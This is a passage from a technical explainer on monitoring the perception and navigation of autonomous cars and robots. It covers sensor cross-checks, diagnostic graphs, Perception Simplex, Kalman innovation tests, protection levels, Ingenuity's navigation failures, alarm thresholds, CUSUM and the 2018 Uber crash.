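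6. Repeat the test over several frames. If 2 percent of frames produce a false mismatch, a monitor running 10 times a second would raise 720 false alarms an hour. If it required three mismatches in a row, and frames were independent, it would raise about one every three and a half hours. The wait adds 0.2 seconds to the detection delay.

Lidar also lets the software compare free space without matching objects. A laser pulse that returns from 60 m has travelled through clear space to get there, so it contradicts a camera detection at 42 m in the same direction. Pulses that return from 30 m in a lane where the camera's detector found nothing are evidence that it missed an object, whatever type of object it is.

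### How small errors cause false disagreement

Waiting for several frames removes intermittent errors but not calibration errors, which persist. Suppose vibration or heat has turned the lidar by 1 degree relative to the camera. At 50 m, its points land 50·tan 1° = 0.87 m to the side. A pedestrian is about half a metre wide, so every lidar point from the pedestrian falls on the background next to them in the camera image. The monitor then registers a pedestrian without lidar points and, beside it, a lidar obstacle that the camera appears to have missed, although both sensors detected the same person.

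A clock error of 0.05 seconds is harmless while everything stands still. If two cars drive toward each other, each at 25 m/s, the gap between them shrinks by 2.5 m in that time. If the self-driving car is also turning at 20 degrees per second, the same error makes the scene appear rotated by 1 degree.

These errors produce different patterns in the residuals, so a monitor that uses all the residuals together can often distinguish them. A rotated sensor displaces every object in the same direction, and by more at greater distances. A clock error causes a displacement that grows with an object's relative speed. A missed object affects only one place in the scene.

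Even well-calibrated sensors may measure different parts of the same object. *RACF* (2026), which describes a system for correcting object distances on a self-driving car, found that direct conversion between lidar range and camera depth was highly unstable for this kind of reason. The system therefore uses the lidar only to decide how far to trust the camera. If r is the difference between the two distances after a rough alignment, the weight of a repaired distance estimate is

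w = [(r − τ_low)/(τ_high − τ_low)]^γ

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Below the lower threshold the system keeps the camera's distance, above the upper one it uses the repaired estimate, and in between it mixes them.

### Which sensor is wrong?

If the radar detects an object 40 m ahead and the camera does not, either the camera has missed a real object or the radar has produced a ghost. The residual between the two sensors is the same in both cases. Slowing down does not require identifying which sensor is wrong, but deciding which one to keep using does.

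When the radar detects an object that the camera does not, a third sensor often resolves the disagreement. If the lidar also detects the object, the camera is probably wrong. However, a majority vote fails when two sensors share a weakness. In fog, the camera and lidar may both miss a car that the radar detects, and a vote would discard the only correct measurement. Designers can allow for this by giving a sensor less weight in conditions known to impair it, such as a camera facing low sun.

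A prediction from past measurements can also serve as the third source. The racing car in *Toward the Cognitive--Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) compares its satellite and lidar positions with its estimator's prediction, and makes an emergency stop if both are far from that prediction.

Some robots have no second sensor to compare with the first. In June 2025 the Japanese lunar lander Resilience hit the Moon hard after its laser range finder produced wrong altitudes in the last few kilometres. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri et al., 2025) cites this case and proposes a method for such robots. The software predicts the results of a set of tests for each possible fault and compares them with the actual results. It also chooses movements that make the predictions differ from one fault to another. For example,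 a camera that finds few points to track may be damaged, or it may be facing a blank surface. If the robot turns towards rough ground and the number of points stays low, damage becomes more likely. The method assumes only one fault at a time, and a car in traffic has little freedom to turn for a better view.

### Diagnostic graphs

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, developed a general method for inferring failures from test results. Their diagnostic graph links each possible failure to the tests it can affect. With three sensors and a test for each pair, if only the camera is wrong, the camera–lidar and camera–radar tests fail while the lidar–radar test passes. A faulty lidar or radar produces a different pattern.

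A system is κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify the failures correctly when there are at most κ of them. With two sensors and one test, κ is 0, because the test fails in the same way whichever sensor is wrong. With three sensors, κ is 1 rather than 2, because if lidar and radar both fail and happen to agree, the results look like a camera failure. For N sources compared in pairs, this problem limits κ to (N − 1)/2.

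Diagnosability also depends on the quality of the tests. Antonante and colleagues applied 18 tests to a car with camera, lidar, radar and a fused output. If the tests reliably fail when anything they cover is wrong, κ is 5. If they may pass, but only when everything they cover is wrong, κ falls to 3. If they may pass whenever anything they cover is wrong, κ is 0. These last tests are the easiest to build, so a practical monitor can usually give only the most probable explanation of the test results.

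The experiments ran Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator, with ten scenarios that included an overturned truck and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck. Every 0.3 seconds, the tests compared the number, positions and classes of the objects in the area that both sensors covered, allowing positions to differ by up to 2.5 m. Comparing numbers is crude, because a missed cyclist and a false detection elsewhere leave the count unchanged. The position test would then pair the cyclist with the false detection and fail, but it would indicate the wrong kind of error.

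The table compares four ways of interpreting the results. Identification means deciding which of 16 possible failures were present, and detection means deciding whether anything had failed.

| Method | Identification accuracy | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect both sources in every failed test | 84.9% | 89.1% |
| Suspect only the source ranked less reliable | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Find the fewest failures that explain the failed tests | 91.1% | 89.1% |
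| Find the most probable failures (factor graph) | 93.3% | 76.7% |

The factor graph learns from labelled examples how often each test misses a failure or raises a false alarm. It made only about 24 more correct decisions out of 2,640 than a fixed ranking of the sources, and its training and test data came from the same ten scenarios. It was worse at detection because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. A designer who only wants the car to slow down can therefore use the simple rule that any failed test raises an alarm. The identification figures also overstate the factor graph's performance, because most of the 16 failures are absent most of the time. It found only 67 percent of the failures that occurred.

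In a separate scenario, a deer crossed the road and the camera missed it. The radar detected the deer, and the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, and the car needed only about 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten repetitions at different times of day and in different weather, the alarm came 7.5 seconds before the collision on average, with no false alarms. But in the first run the alarm stopped for a few metres. The deer had left the radar's field of view, and the camera and the lidar detector both missed it, so their outputs matched. A monitor that stored the earlier detection could have kept the alarm on.

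### When fusion hides a fault

All of these tests need a separate output from each sensor. Late fusion provides this because it interprets each sensor's data separately and combines the results near the end. Early fusion combines raw data or simple features first, and one network then produces a single list of objects, which leaves no separate outputs to compare. If the camera fails and the lidar compensates, the list may stay correct, and the car continues without a working backup. A later lidar fault can then cause a collision that a working camera would have prevented.

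Fusion may also fail to compensate for a degraded sensor. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five fusion systems with either the camera images or the radar data damaged. Strong motion blur reduced the average precision of one object detector by 25 percent, while removing 70 percent of the radar points reduced it by only 3 percent. For one system that estimates distances, the blur increased the average error fivefold. The radar data were intact during the blur tests, but the networks relied too heavily on the camera for the radar to correct the errors.

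Keeping camera and lidar data separate until late in processing, as Apollo does, preserves evidence for a monitor but does not by itself make the car safe. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) simulated faults such as raindrops on the lens and compared each drive with the same drive without the fault. They found safety violations that occurred only with the faults, and reproduced more than 60 percent of them in physical tests.

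### An independent check for obstacles

A designer can also add a second, much simpler obstacle detector with the authority to brake. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) chose this approach in *Perception Simplex* after reviewing four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three of them, the driving system did not detect the object in its path. In the fourth, the system ignored a pedestrian because its classification of her changed. A detector that only had to establish that something solid was there could have reacted in all four.

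The check uses a lidar and no neural network. The lidar's lasers are stacked vertically, so in each direction they produce a column of points that starts on the ground near the car. The line from one point to the next is level on flat ground and rises steeply on an obstacle, so the check marks an obstacle when the slope changes by more than 10 degrees. If the learned detector has detected nothing there and the car could hit the obstacle, the check applies the brakes.

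Because the routine is plain geometry, Bansal and colleagues could prove which obstacles it will detect. The minimum height rises with distance, since the laser beams spread apart. If the routine is certain to detect a relevant obstacle early enough to leave a stopping distance D, the car can avoid stationary obstacles at speeds up to

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

where a is the deceleration and L is the delay before braking. For their simulated car, with a = 7.5 m/s² and L = 0.01 s, the limit was 17.7 m/s (64 km/h). This corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 m for an obstacle 0.75 m high. The assumed delay was optimistic, since the check's two programs took up to 0.048 seconds in total, but the longer delay lowers the limit only to 17.4 m/s.

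They tested the routine on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison confirmed that the routine had detected 7,402 of them. After inspecting the other 163 by hand, the researchers attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to one vehicle that the routine had split into several boxes. They concluded that the routine had missed nothing. Many of the labels show the same object in successive frames, so the test covered fewer than 7,565 distinct obstacles. In simulation, they deleted obstacles from the learned detector's output. Below the speed limit, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked fully from the start.

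The proof holds only if the laser pulses return. The researchers' rule of thumb is that haze shortens a lidar's range tenfold and dense fog a hundredfold. Dense fog would therefore cut a 100 m range to 1 m, but the simulated lidar's nearest ground point was 3.9 m away. The routine needs a ground point to start from, so the guarantee would fail at any speed. Mirror-like, transparent or very dark surfaces can also make it fail. The check can only brake, and it responds only to missed obstacles. If the learned detector finds the deer but the planner still drives into it, the check does not intervene.

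*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the check to air taxis. The check's main practical drawback is that it can slow the car substantially even when the learned detector is working. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by first requesting a new plan from the driving software and braking only if that plan is unsafe too.

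### Failures that sensors share

Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one object in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same object with probability

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or once in a million. Now suppose that 5 percent of each sensor's misses come from a cause that affects both. The probability becomes

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

or about 5 in 100,000, which is roughly 50 times as high. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause. Even if engineers eliminated every other miss, 5 in 100,000 would remain. Reducing the shared portion from 5 to 1 percent would lower the figure to about 1 in 100,000.

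The second sensor is still worth having. The camera misses 100 of 100,000 objects, and without a radar all of these misses may be silent. Comparing the camera with the radar can reveal about 95 of them, which reduces silent failures twentyfold. We would expect a thousandfold reduction if the two sensors failed independently.

Shared causes include a common power supply, a common clock, road spray and gaps in the training data of both detectors. The 5 percent here is only an illustration. The true share is hard to measure because the car records no mismatch when both sensors miss an object.

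### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Waymo and Apollo combine cameras with lidar, while Tesla relies on cameras. Tesla argues that a second kind of sensor adds ambiguity. When radar and camera disagree, the software has to choose between them, and a wrong choice can cause needless braking or a crash. The premise is sound, because a disagreement between two sensors does not reveal which one is wrong, a calibration error of 1 degree can make accurate readings appear to conflict, and radar produces ghost detections. Every additional sensor also needs calibration and maintenance.

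But removing the radar eliminates the disagreement without correcting the camera's errors. If the camera misses a car in fog, no other sensor can now reveal the mistake. Tesla can compare cameras with overlapping views, which would expose a dirty lens or a shifted mount, but fog and darkness affect all the cameras at once. The US investigation of Tesla's degradation detector concerns conditions of this kind, but it cannot settle the dispute. Comparing Tesla's and Waymo's crash rates would not isolate the effect of the sensors either, because the companies also differ in their software, their maps and the places where they drive.

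The ambiguity argument is strongest when the second sensor feeds the planner directly, because each ghost detection can then change the car's path. If the sensor feeds only a monitor, a ghost causes a false alarm, which does little harm if the car slows gently instead of braking hard.

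## Checking object tracks and position estimates over time

A robot can also compare what it perceives now with what it perceived moments ago, which requires no second sensor. This comparison would have kept the alarm on in the deer scenario.

### Rules for object tracks

A tracker groups detections from successive frames into a track when they probably come from the same object. Real objects move continuously and rarely change type, so developers can write rules for tracks without knowing what is in the scene. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) describes a flicker rule, under which no object should appear or disappear for less than a chosen time T. An object's class should also stay constant. Changes in class can be deadly, as in the pedestrian crash that Bansal and colleagues reviewed.

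Other rules concern where objects can go. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) includes a rule that an object that leaves the image on the right may reappear only from the right during the next second. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that checks formal rules of this kind while the perception system runs. Monitors can also learn rules from data. Ferreira and colleagues describe one that learns the usual size of a bounding box at each place in the image.

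For a car with a camera running at 10 frames per second, a rule could read as follows:

The monitor raises an alarm when an object has been tracked for at least 1 second and the detector then misses it in three frames in a row, even though its predicted position is within 60 m, inside the camera's view, and not hidden by another object.

Suppose a detector running at 10 frames per second finds a clearly visible pedestrian in 90 percent of frames, and its misses are independent. A monitor that raises an alarm after three consecutive misses would do so about 32 times an hour for each pedestrian in view. Most of these alarms would be false, because the tracker can carry the pedestrian's position forward for 0.3 seconds. Requiring five misses reduces the rate to about one alarm every three hours but adds 0.2 seconds to the detection delay. The actual rate would be higher because misses cluster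 in practice, since a confusing background in one frame is usually still there in the next.

Some false alarms come from events that the rule did not allow for. A pedestrian may get into a parked car, or get on a bicycle and be correctly relabelled as a cyclist. Others come from tracker mistakes, such as swapping the identities of two people who cross paths. *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (2021) guarantees that its monitor will detect class changes, but only if the tracker's position error stays within a known bound. Sensor noise makes it hard to enforce speed limits on tracks. A pedestrian moves at most about 0.3 m between frames, but a camera's distance estimate may be off by 2 m, so the monitor has to average over many frames to recognise a real jump.

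A track rule can also only check objects that have a track, so it cannot reveal a child whom the detector never finds. Rahman and colleagues describe a partial remedy by Ramanagopal and colleagues, who searched for missed objects by comparing detections between two cameras as well as over time. Consistent errors still pass these rules, as when a detector labels an overturned truck as a building in every frame.

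### The innovation test

A robot commonly estimates its own position with a Kalman filter, which alternates between prediction and correction. The filter predicts the new position from the previous estimate and the measured motion, and increases its uncertainty because motion measurements are never exact. When a position measurement arrives, the difference between the measurement and the prediction is a residual called the innovation. The filter corrects its estimate by a fraction of this difference, called the gain, which is larger when the prediction is less certain relative to the measurement.

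The filter also computes how large the innovation ought to be. If ν is the innovation and S its expected covariance, the normalized squared innovation is

q = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν

With two independent axes, q is ν_x²/σ_x² + ν_y²/σ_y². Suppose that on each axis the standard deviation is 0.4 m for the prediction and 0.3 m for the sensor. The innovation then has a standard deviation of √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 m on each axis. If the measurement is 1.5 m from the prediction on both axes, q is 9 + 9 = 18. When everything works and the errors are Gaussian, q stays below 13.8 in 99.9 percent of updates, so this measurement fails the test.

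At 10 updates per second, the remaining 0.1 percent amounts to 36 failed tests an hour in a healthy system. Estimators therefore often discard a measurement that fails and raise an alarm only if the failures persist. *Vision-Based Navigation for Mars Helicopters* (Delaune, 2021) describes a test flight on Earth in which the drone's range finder hit a 7 m street light instead of the ground. The test rejected the reading, and the position estimate was unaffected. Discarding measurements is risky when the estimate is wrong, because the filter may reject the measurements that would correct it.

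*Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists this test among those that work without knowing the true position. The test checks whether the measurements fit the filter's assumptions. If the developers had set the expected standard deviation to 1 m instead of 0.5 m, the same innovation would have given a q of 4.5 and passed.

### Why a slow drift passes

Suppose the position sensor in this example starts to drift sideways by 1 cm per update, or 10 cm per second, while the predicted motion stays accurate. The filter's gain is 0.4²/0.5² = 0.64, so each update moves the estimate 64 percent of the way to the false measurement. The innovation grows until this correction equals the drift per update:

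ν = drift per update / gain = 1 cm / 0.64 ≈ 1.6 cm

Apart from ordinary noise, the gap between the measured and predicted positions stays constant and adds about 0.001 to q. After a minute the estimate has drifted 6 m, but the gap is still too small for the test to detect. A sudden jump of 6 m would have given a q of 144. Even a drift of 1 m per second would add only about 0.1.

Comparing each measurement with the filter's prediction is a weak test for gradual sensor drift, because earlier bad measurements have already shifted the prediction. Adding up small residuals over time, as cumulative-sum tests do, makes a persistent offset easier to detect. Engineers can also run a second filter that leaves out the suspect sensor. If the second filter has another source of position, the two estimates move apart as the drift grows.

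NASA's Ingenuity helicopter, which flew on Mars from 2021 to 2024, measured its motion with an inertial unit, its height with a laser range finder, and its movement over the ground by tracking features such as rocks with a downward-facing camera. *Flight Control System for NASA’s Mars Helicopter* explains that the helicopter had no absolute reference for horizontal position or heading, so its estimates of both could drift. The software also assumed flat ground. On Flight 9, a 625 m trip over sharp slopes, the position error reached 38.5 m, according to Delaune, although the velocity estimates stayed accurate and the helicopter flew smoothly. Engineers calculated the error afterwards from images taken from orbit. The camera software switched to a new reference image every third of a second, so it never compared the view with an image old enough to reveal the drift.

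### Protection levels

Passing a residual test does not bound the remaining error in a robot's position estimate. Satellite navigation engineers bound this error with integrity monitoring, which aircraft need for landing. The alert limit is the largest position error the task can tolerate. The receiver continually computes a protection level, a bound that the true error exceeds only with a small stated probability, even if a fault has gone undetected. When the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system raises an alarm. The survey *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026) derives the permitted probability from a hazard analysis.

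A car 2 m wide in the centre of a 3.5 m lane has 0.75 m to spare on each side. The designer might reserve 0.25 m of that for steering errors and set the alert limit at 0.5 m. The car continues if the protection level is 0.4 m, but the monitor raises an alarm if it is 0.9 m, even if the actual error is only 5 cm. The dangerous case is an actual error of 0.7 m with a protection level of 0.4 m. Engineers call this hazardous misleading information, though Yan and colleagues count it only if no effective warning arrives within the permitted time.

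Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, compute the level for each axis as

PL = g·λ + k·σ

The first part covers undetected faults, where λ is the largest effect of a fault on the residuals that the test could still miss with the permitted probability, and g is the worst-case position error per unit of that effect. The second part covers ordinary noise, where σ is the standard deviation of the position and k depends on the permitted risk.

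Some faults don't show up in the residuals. Suppose a robot finds its position by matching lidar points to a map of identical lamp posts 30 m apart. If it matches every post to the next one along, the residuals are zero but the position is 30 m wrong. Because g is infinite for such a fault, the engineer has to limit which faults the calculation covers, for example by assuming that only one measurement is wrong at a time.

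### Protection levels for cameras

Li and Waslander (2019), in *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization*, adapted the satellite method to drones that locate themselves by camera. On a standard set of recorded flights, their bound on position error was significantly more reliable than the usual three standard deviations. *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization* (2021) computes separate sideways, forward and vertical bounds for a car that compares camera images with a lidar map.

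Bruvik and colleagues studied aircraft landings in which a neural network marks known points of the runway in an image and software calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. They simulated an aircraft 1 km from the runway, with a one-pixel standard deviation of error in each image coordinate. With only the four runway corners, the protection level along the approach path was more than 400 m, which is useless at that distance. Four corners give eight coordinates for six unknowns, which leaves only two extra coordinates for checking consistency. With 20 points, the protection level fell to about 32 m.

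The level also depends on distance. At 2 km, it was more than 700 m with four corners. A small pitch error moves the runway in the image in almost the same way as a change in distance, so the level at 2 km fell below 140 m when another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation.

These numbers depend on assumptions that are well supported for satellites but not for neural networks. Decades of monitoring have shown how often satellites fail. Bruvik and colleagues had no such record for their network, so they assumed that it misplaces each point in one image out of 10,000, independently of the others. If so, two or more of the four corners are wrong together in about 6 out of 100 million images, well within the total permitted risk of 1 in 100,000. But a network that mistakes a taxiway marking for the runway's edge misplaces two corners at once. If this happened in one image out of 10,000,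 the risk would be ten times the permitted total. The method cannot monitor such double faults with only four corners, so it could not give a valid protection level.

The network's estimates of its pixel errors also have to be accurate, because the protection level is proportional to them. If the true errors are twice the estimates, the protection level should be twice as large too. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), which proposes a positioning system for road tunnels, therefore uses the term "protection level" only for a bound that has passed tests of its coverage, its rate of false reassurance and its time to alert. Until then, it calls the bound a candidate. The runway figures are also candidates by that standard, because they come from simulated points and an assumed fault rate.

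### Ingenuity's navigation failures

The Ingenuity helicopter was flying 10 m above the ground at 4 m/s on Flight 6, in May 2021. According to NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by chief pilot Håvard Grip, the system lost one camera image about 54 seconds into the flight, and every later image had an inaccurate timestamp. The position estimator used each timestamp to predict where ground features should appear in the image, compared that with where they did appear, and used the difference to correct its estimate. Because the timestamps were wrong, it kept correcting for "phantom errors", and the helicopter swung back and forth, tilting by more than 20 degrees.

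A timing error of one frame, or 1/30 of a second, could produce a noticeable mismatch. If the helicopter tilts at 20 degrees per second at a height of 10 m, the camera's view moves about 12 cm across the ground in that time.

The estimator computed these mismatches, but its 21 estimated numbers covered position, velocity, attitude, sensor biases and the helicopter's pose at the reference image. None represented a clock error, so the estimator could attribute the mismatches only to the helicopter's motion or its inertial unit. Its filter for bad features did not catch the error because it discards features that move differently from the rest, and a wrong timestamp displaces them all together. Simply comparing the number of images with the number of timestamps would probably have exposed the problem.

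Ingenuity landed safely within about 5 m of its target. NASA credits a control system designed to tolerate large timing errors and the decision to ignore the camera during the final descent, which stopped the swinging before touchdown.

The team then changed the software to handle lost images, which worked for 46 flights. On Flight 53, in July 2023, more images were lost than the change allowed for. NASA's JPL, which built the helicopter, reports in *NASA’s Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Flies Again After Unscheduled Landing* (2023) that the mismatch between the images and the inertial data triggered an automatic landing after 74 seconds. NASA's *The Long Wait* calls it Ingenuity's first emergency landing on Mars, so the more violent failure on Flight 6 had not triggered one.

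JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) describes the Ingenuity helicopter's last flight, Flight 72, a short hop over nearly featureless sand ripples in January 2024. About 20 seconds after takeoff, the navigation system could not find enough features to track. Within the next 12 seconds, the helicopter hit the ground while moving sideways too fast, and its rotor blades broke. JPL considers the lack of surface texture the most likely cause, though the limited data leave other explanations possible.

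An innovation test is little use when the camera finds no features to track, because the estimator then has no camera innovations to test. Counting the features is a better check, and Han and colleagues use it as an example of a reliability test. But the count doesn't replace the velocity information lost with the features. If the estimated tilt is off by 1 degree, the horizontal acceleration computed from the inertial unit alone is off by about 0.065 m/s² in Martian gravity, which adds up to a velocity error of 0.8 m/s over 12 seconds.

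Ingenuity was designed to touch down with a sideways speed of up to about 0.5 m/s. On Flight 71, according to SpaceNews, navigation trouble over the same kind of terrain triggered an emergency landing, but the helicopter still touched down at about 2.5 m/s. A bound on the velocity error, computed like a protection level, would have grown as the features disappeared. To prevent the crash, it would have had to trigger an alarm before the helicopter reached terrain where it could no longer measure its speed for a landing. The navigation system was already "starting to struggle" on Flight 70, but it still performed within the range of earlier flights.

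## Setting the alarm threshold

To choose the threshold for a monitor's suspicion score, an engineer has to estimate how often it will cause false alarms and weigh the harm from those alarms against the harm from missed failures.

### From frames to hours

A small error rate per frame can still produce many false alarms. At 10 frames per second, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of frames, as the innovation test does, raises 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring three flagged frames in a row delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds and would reduce the rate to about one false alarm in 28,000 hours if errors were independent from frame to frame.

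But false flags cluster, just as a detector's misses do. If each false flag had a 50 percent chance of recurring in the next frame, the 36 flagged frames would form about 18 runs an hour. A quarter of those runs would last at least three frames, causing about 4.5 false alarms an hour.

Developers have to count false alarms on long recordings of normal operation. Even 30 hours without a false alarm is consistent with a true rate of one every 10 hours.

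### How many alarms are real

Suppose perception fails dangerously once every 100 hours, and the monitor catches 95 percent of these failures but also raises one false alarm every 10 hours. In 1,000 hours, there are on average 10 failures, 9.5 correct alarms, and 100 false alarms. Only about 9 percent of the alarms are real.

Catching every failure would hardly change the share of alarms that are real, but reducing false alarms to one every 100 hours would raise it to 49 percent. Better perception lowers the share, to less than 5 percent if perception failed half as often and the monitor stayed the same. A monitor's AUROC doesn't reflect any of this, because it doesn't depend on how rare failures are.

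### The cost of each mistake

An alarm that is usually false can still be worth acting on. Let p be the probability that perception has failed, C_false the cost of responding needlessly and C_miss the cost of ignoring a real failure. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_false, and carrying on has an expected cost of p·C_miss. The robot should respond when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

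*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas et al., 2024) traces research on rejecting doubtful answers back to Chow's 1970 work.

If a miss is 50 times as bad as braking hard for nothing, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 percent, so the car should brake hard for an alarm that has a 9 percent chance of being real. If slowing gently for nothing is only a tenth as bad as braking hard for nothing, its threshold is about 0.2 percent. The formula assumes that the response prevents all the harm from a miss, but gentle slowing may not. If it prevents only half, C_miss is halved and the threshold rises to 0.4 percent, still a fifth of the threshold for hard braking. A car can therefore start slowing on weak evidence and brake hard only when the evidence is stronger.

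The rule requires a true probability, and a monitor's score may not be one. Developers often tune monitors on data with many failures. If half the frames in that data are failures, a score of 50 percent may be accurate for those frames. On a road where one frame in 1,000 is a failure, the same evidence implies a probability of only 0.1 percent.

The harms are also hard to estimate, but a US investigation of Tesla gives some evidence about needless braking. NHTSA opened the investigation in February 2022, after drivers complained that their cars had slowed suddenly on clear roads, and closed it on June 29, 2026. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars and 1,182 complaints. Typically, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override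 the braking, and NHTSA identified no crashes.

NHTSA closed the case partly because of the "low demonstrated hazard", but said that closing it did not rule out a defect. The absence of crashes is weaker evidence of low hazard for a robotaxi, because it has no driver to press the accelerator.

Some of Tesla's data matched the mid-2021 change to cameras alone. This is hard to reconcile with Tesla's argument that a second kind of sensor leads to needless braking, although the first camera-only software may have been immature. Tesla released two updates to address the problem in early 2022. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Complaints also followed publicity, so they are a poor measure of how often the braking happened. They also don't show whether the updates made the cars miss more real obstacles.

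### Adding up evidence over time

Requiring three flagged frames in a row wastes evidence, because one normal frame resets the count. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give it as

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + ℓ(x_n)), with ℓ(x) = log( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

Here x_n is the latest residual or score, f₀ is its probability density while perception works, and f₁ is its density after a failure. On average, ℓ is negative before the failure and positive afterwards, so W stays near zero and then climbs. The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b.

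The mean time to false alarm is the average number of frames the test runs before its first alarm when nothing is wrong. Setting the threshold b to ln T makes this at least T frames. The average detection delay is then roughly b/D frames, where D is the average of ℓ after the failure. T grows exponentially with b, while the delay grows only linearly.

Suppose a residual has a standard deviation of 1, and a failure shifts its mean from 0 to 1. Then ℓ(x) = x − 0.5 and D = 0.5. At 10 frames per second, one false alarm every 10 hours gives T = 360,000 frames and b = 12.8, so the delay is about 2.6 seconds. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds less than half a second to the delay. Testing each frame separately at the same false alarm rate would take about eight minutes on average to detect the shift.

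Even a 2.6-second delay is too long for the car that had 1.6 seconds to detect an obstacle at 100 m. If the failure shifted the mean by 2 instead of 1, the delay would fall to about 0.6 seconds. The size of the shift therefore affects the delay more than fine adjustments to b do.

According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), Lorden showed that CUSUM achieves the shortest possible worst-case detection delay as false alarms become very rare. The result assumes that the engineer knows the probability densities before and after the change. The standard version also assumes that observations are independent, but consecutive frames are correlated.

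*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) relaxes both assumptions. Its method monitors the part of a car's software that predicts where other vehicles will go, comparing each prediction with the path the vehicle actually took. In three sets of real traffic recordings, the prediction errors switched between a low and a high level even in ordinary driving, for example when traffic became dense. A simple test could mistake each switch for a failure.

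Their method groups the errors into blocks of 50 and looks at pairs of consecutive errors, which reflect how the level switches as well as how large the errors are. It measures the distance d between the pairs in a block and those from the training data, and updates

W = max(0, W + d − ζ)

where ζ is an allowance for ordinary variation. Guo and Su give a lower bound on the mean time to false alarm that grows exponentially with the threshold, and an upper bound on the delay that grows in proportion to it. The guarantee requires that ordinary errors follow the two-level model, that the training data represent them well, and that the failure changes the errors by more than ζ.

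At similar false-alarm rates, the method reduced the delay by 15 to 35 percent compared with the best rival sequential test. In one comparison, the delay was 17.5 time steps instead of 26.9. It is unclear how a method that checks for an alarm after every 50 errors achieved such a short delay, unless it used overlapping blocks. Guo and Su also tested a CUSUM variant designed for unknown failures, which was about as fast as their method, at 16.4 steps compared with 16.7.

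Guo and Su created the failures in these tests artificially by shifting recorded paths by up to 1 m, which raised the average prediction error from 1.17 to 2.89 m. On a road, the method also cannot fully score a three-second prediction until three seconds have passed. Like a track rule, it cannot reveal a pedestrian whom the detector never finds. It is better suited to detecting that a car has entered traffic whose movements it predicts badly than to triggering an emergency stop.

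### Uber's one-second wait

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software kept changing its classification of her. According to a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the software also had a built-in delay to guard against false alarms.

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. It then withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to intervene if the danger was real, but the car did not alert them when the delay began.

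The car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before, while travelling at 43 mph. The wait took up one second, leaving 0.2 seconds to respond. The permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard merely to reduce the impact. Instead, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at about 39 mph. The operator had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact.

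Roughly estimated from the recorded speeds, the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 30 mph if the brakes had responded at once under the limits then in force. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on the rate of change of deceleration to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 22 mph. The earlier limit on how quickly braking could build up therefore mattered almost as much as the wait.

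Volvo's own emergency braking system, which was off during automated driving, might have prevented the crash. Volvo ran a simulation that assumed ideal sensors, and the system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement.

The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a response may be technically reasonable in a system under development, but concluded that not braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk. Under the rule that weighs the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed emergencies, Uber's design made sense only if the operator would reliably catch the real emergencies. An alert at the start of the one-second suppression period would have done little harm if it was false.

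NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records that Uber later removed the delay and allowed hard braking to reduce an impact. Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph and had changed other software too, so this does not show the delay was unnecessary at 45 mph.

### Calibrating on successful runs

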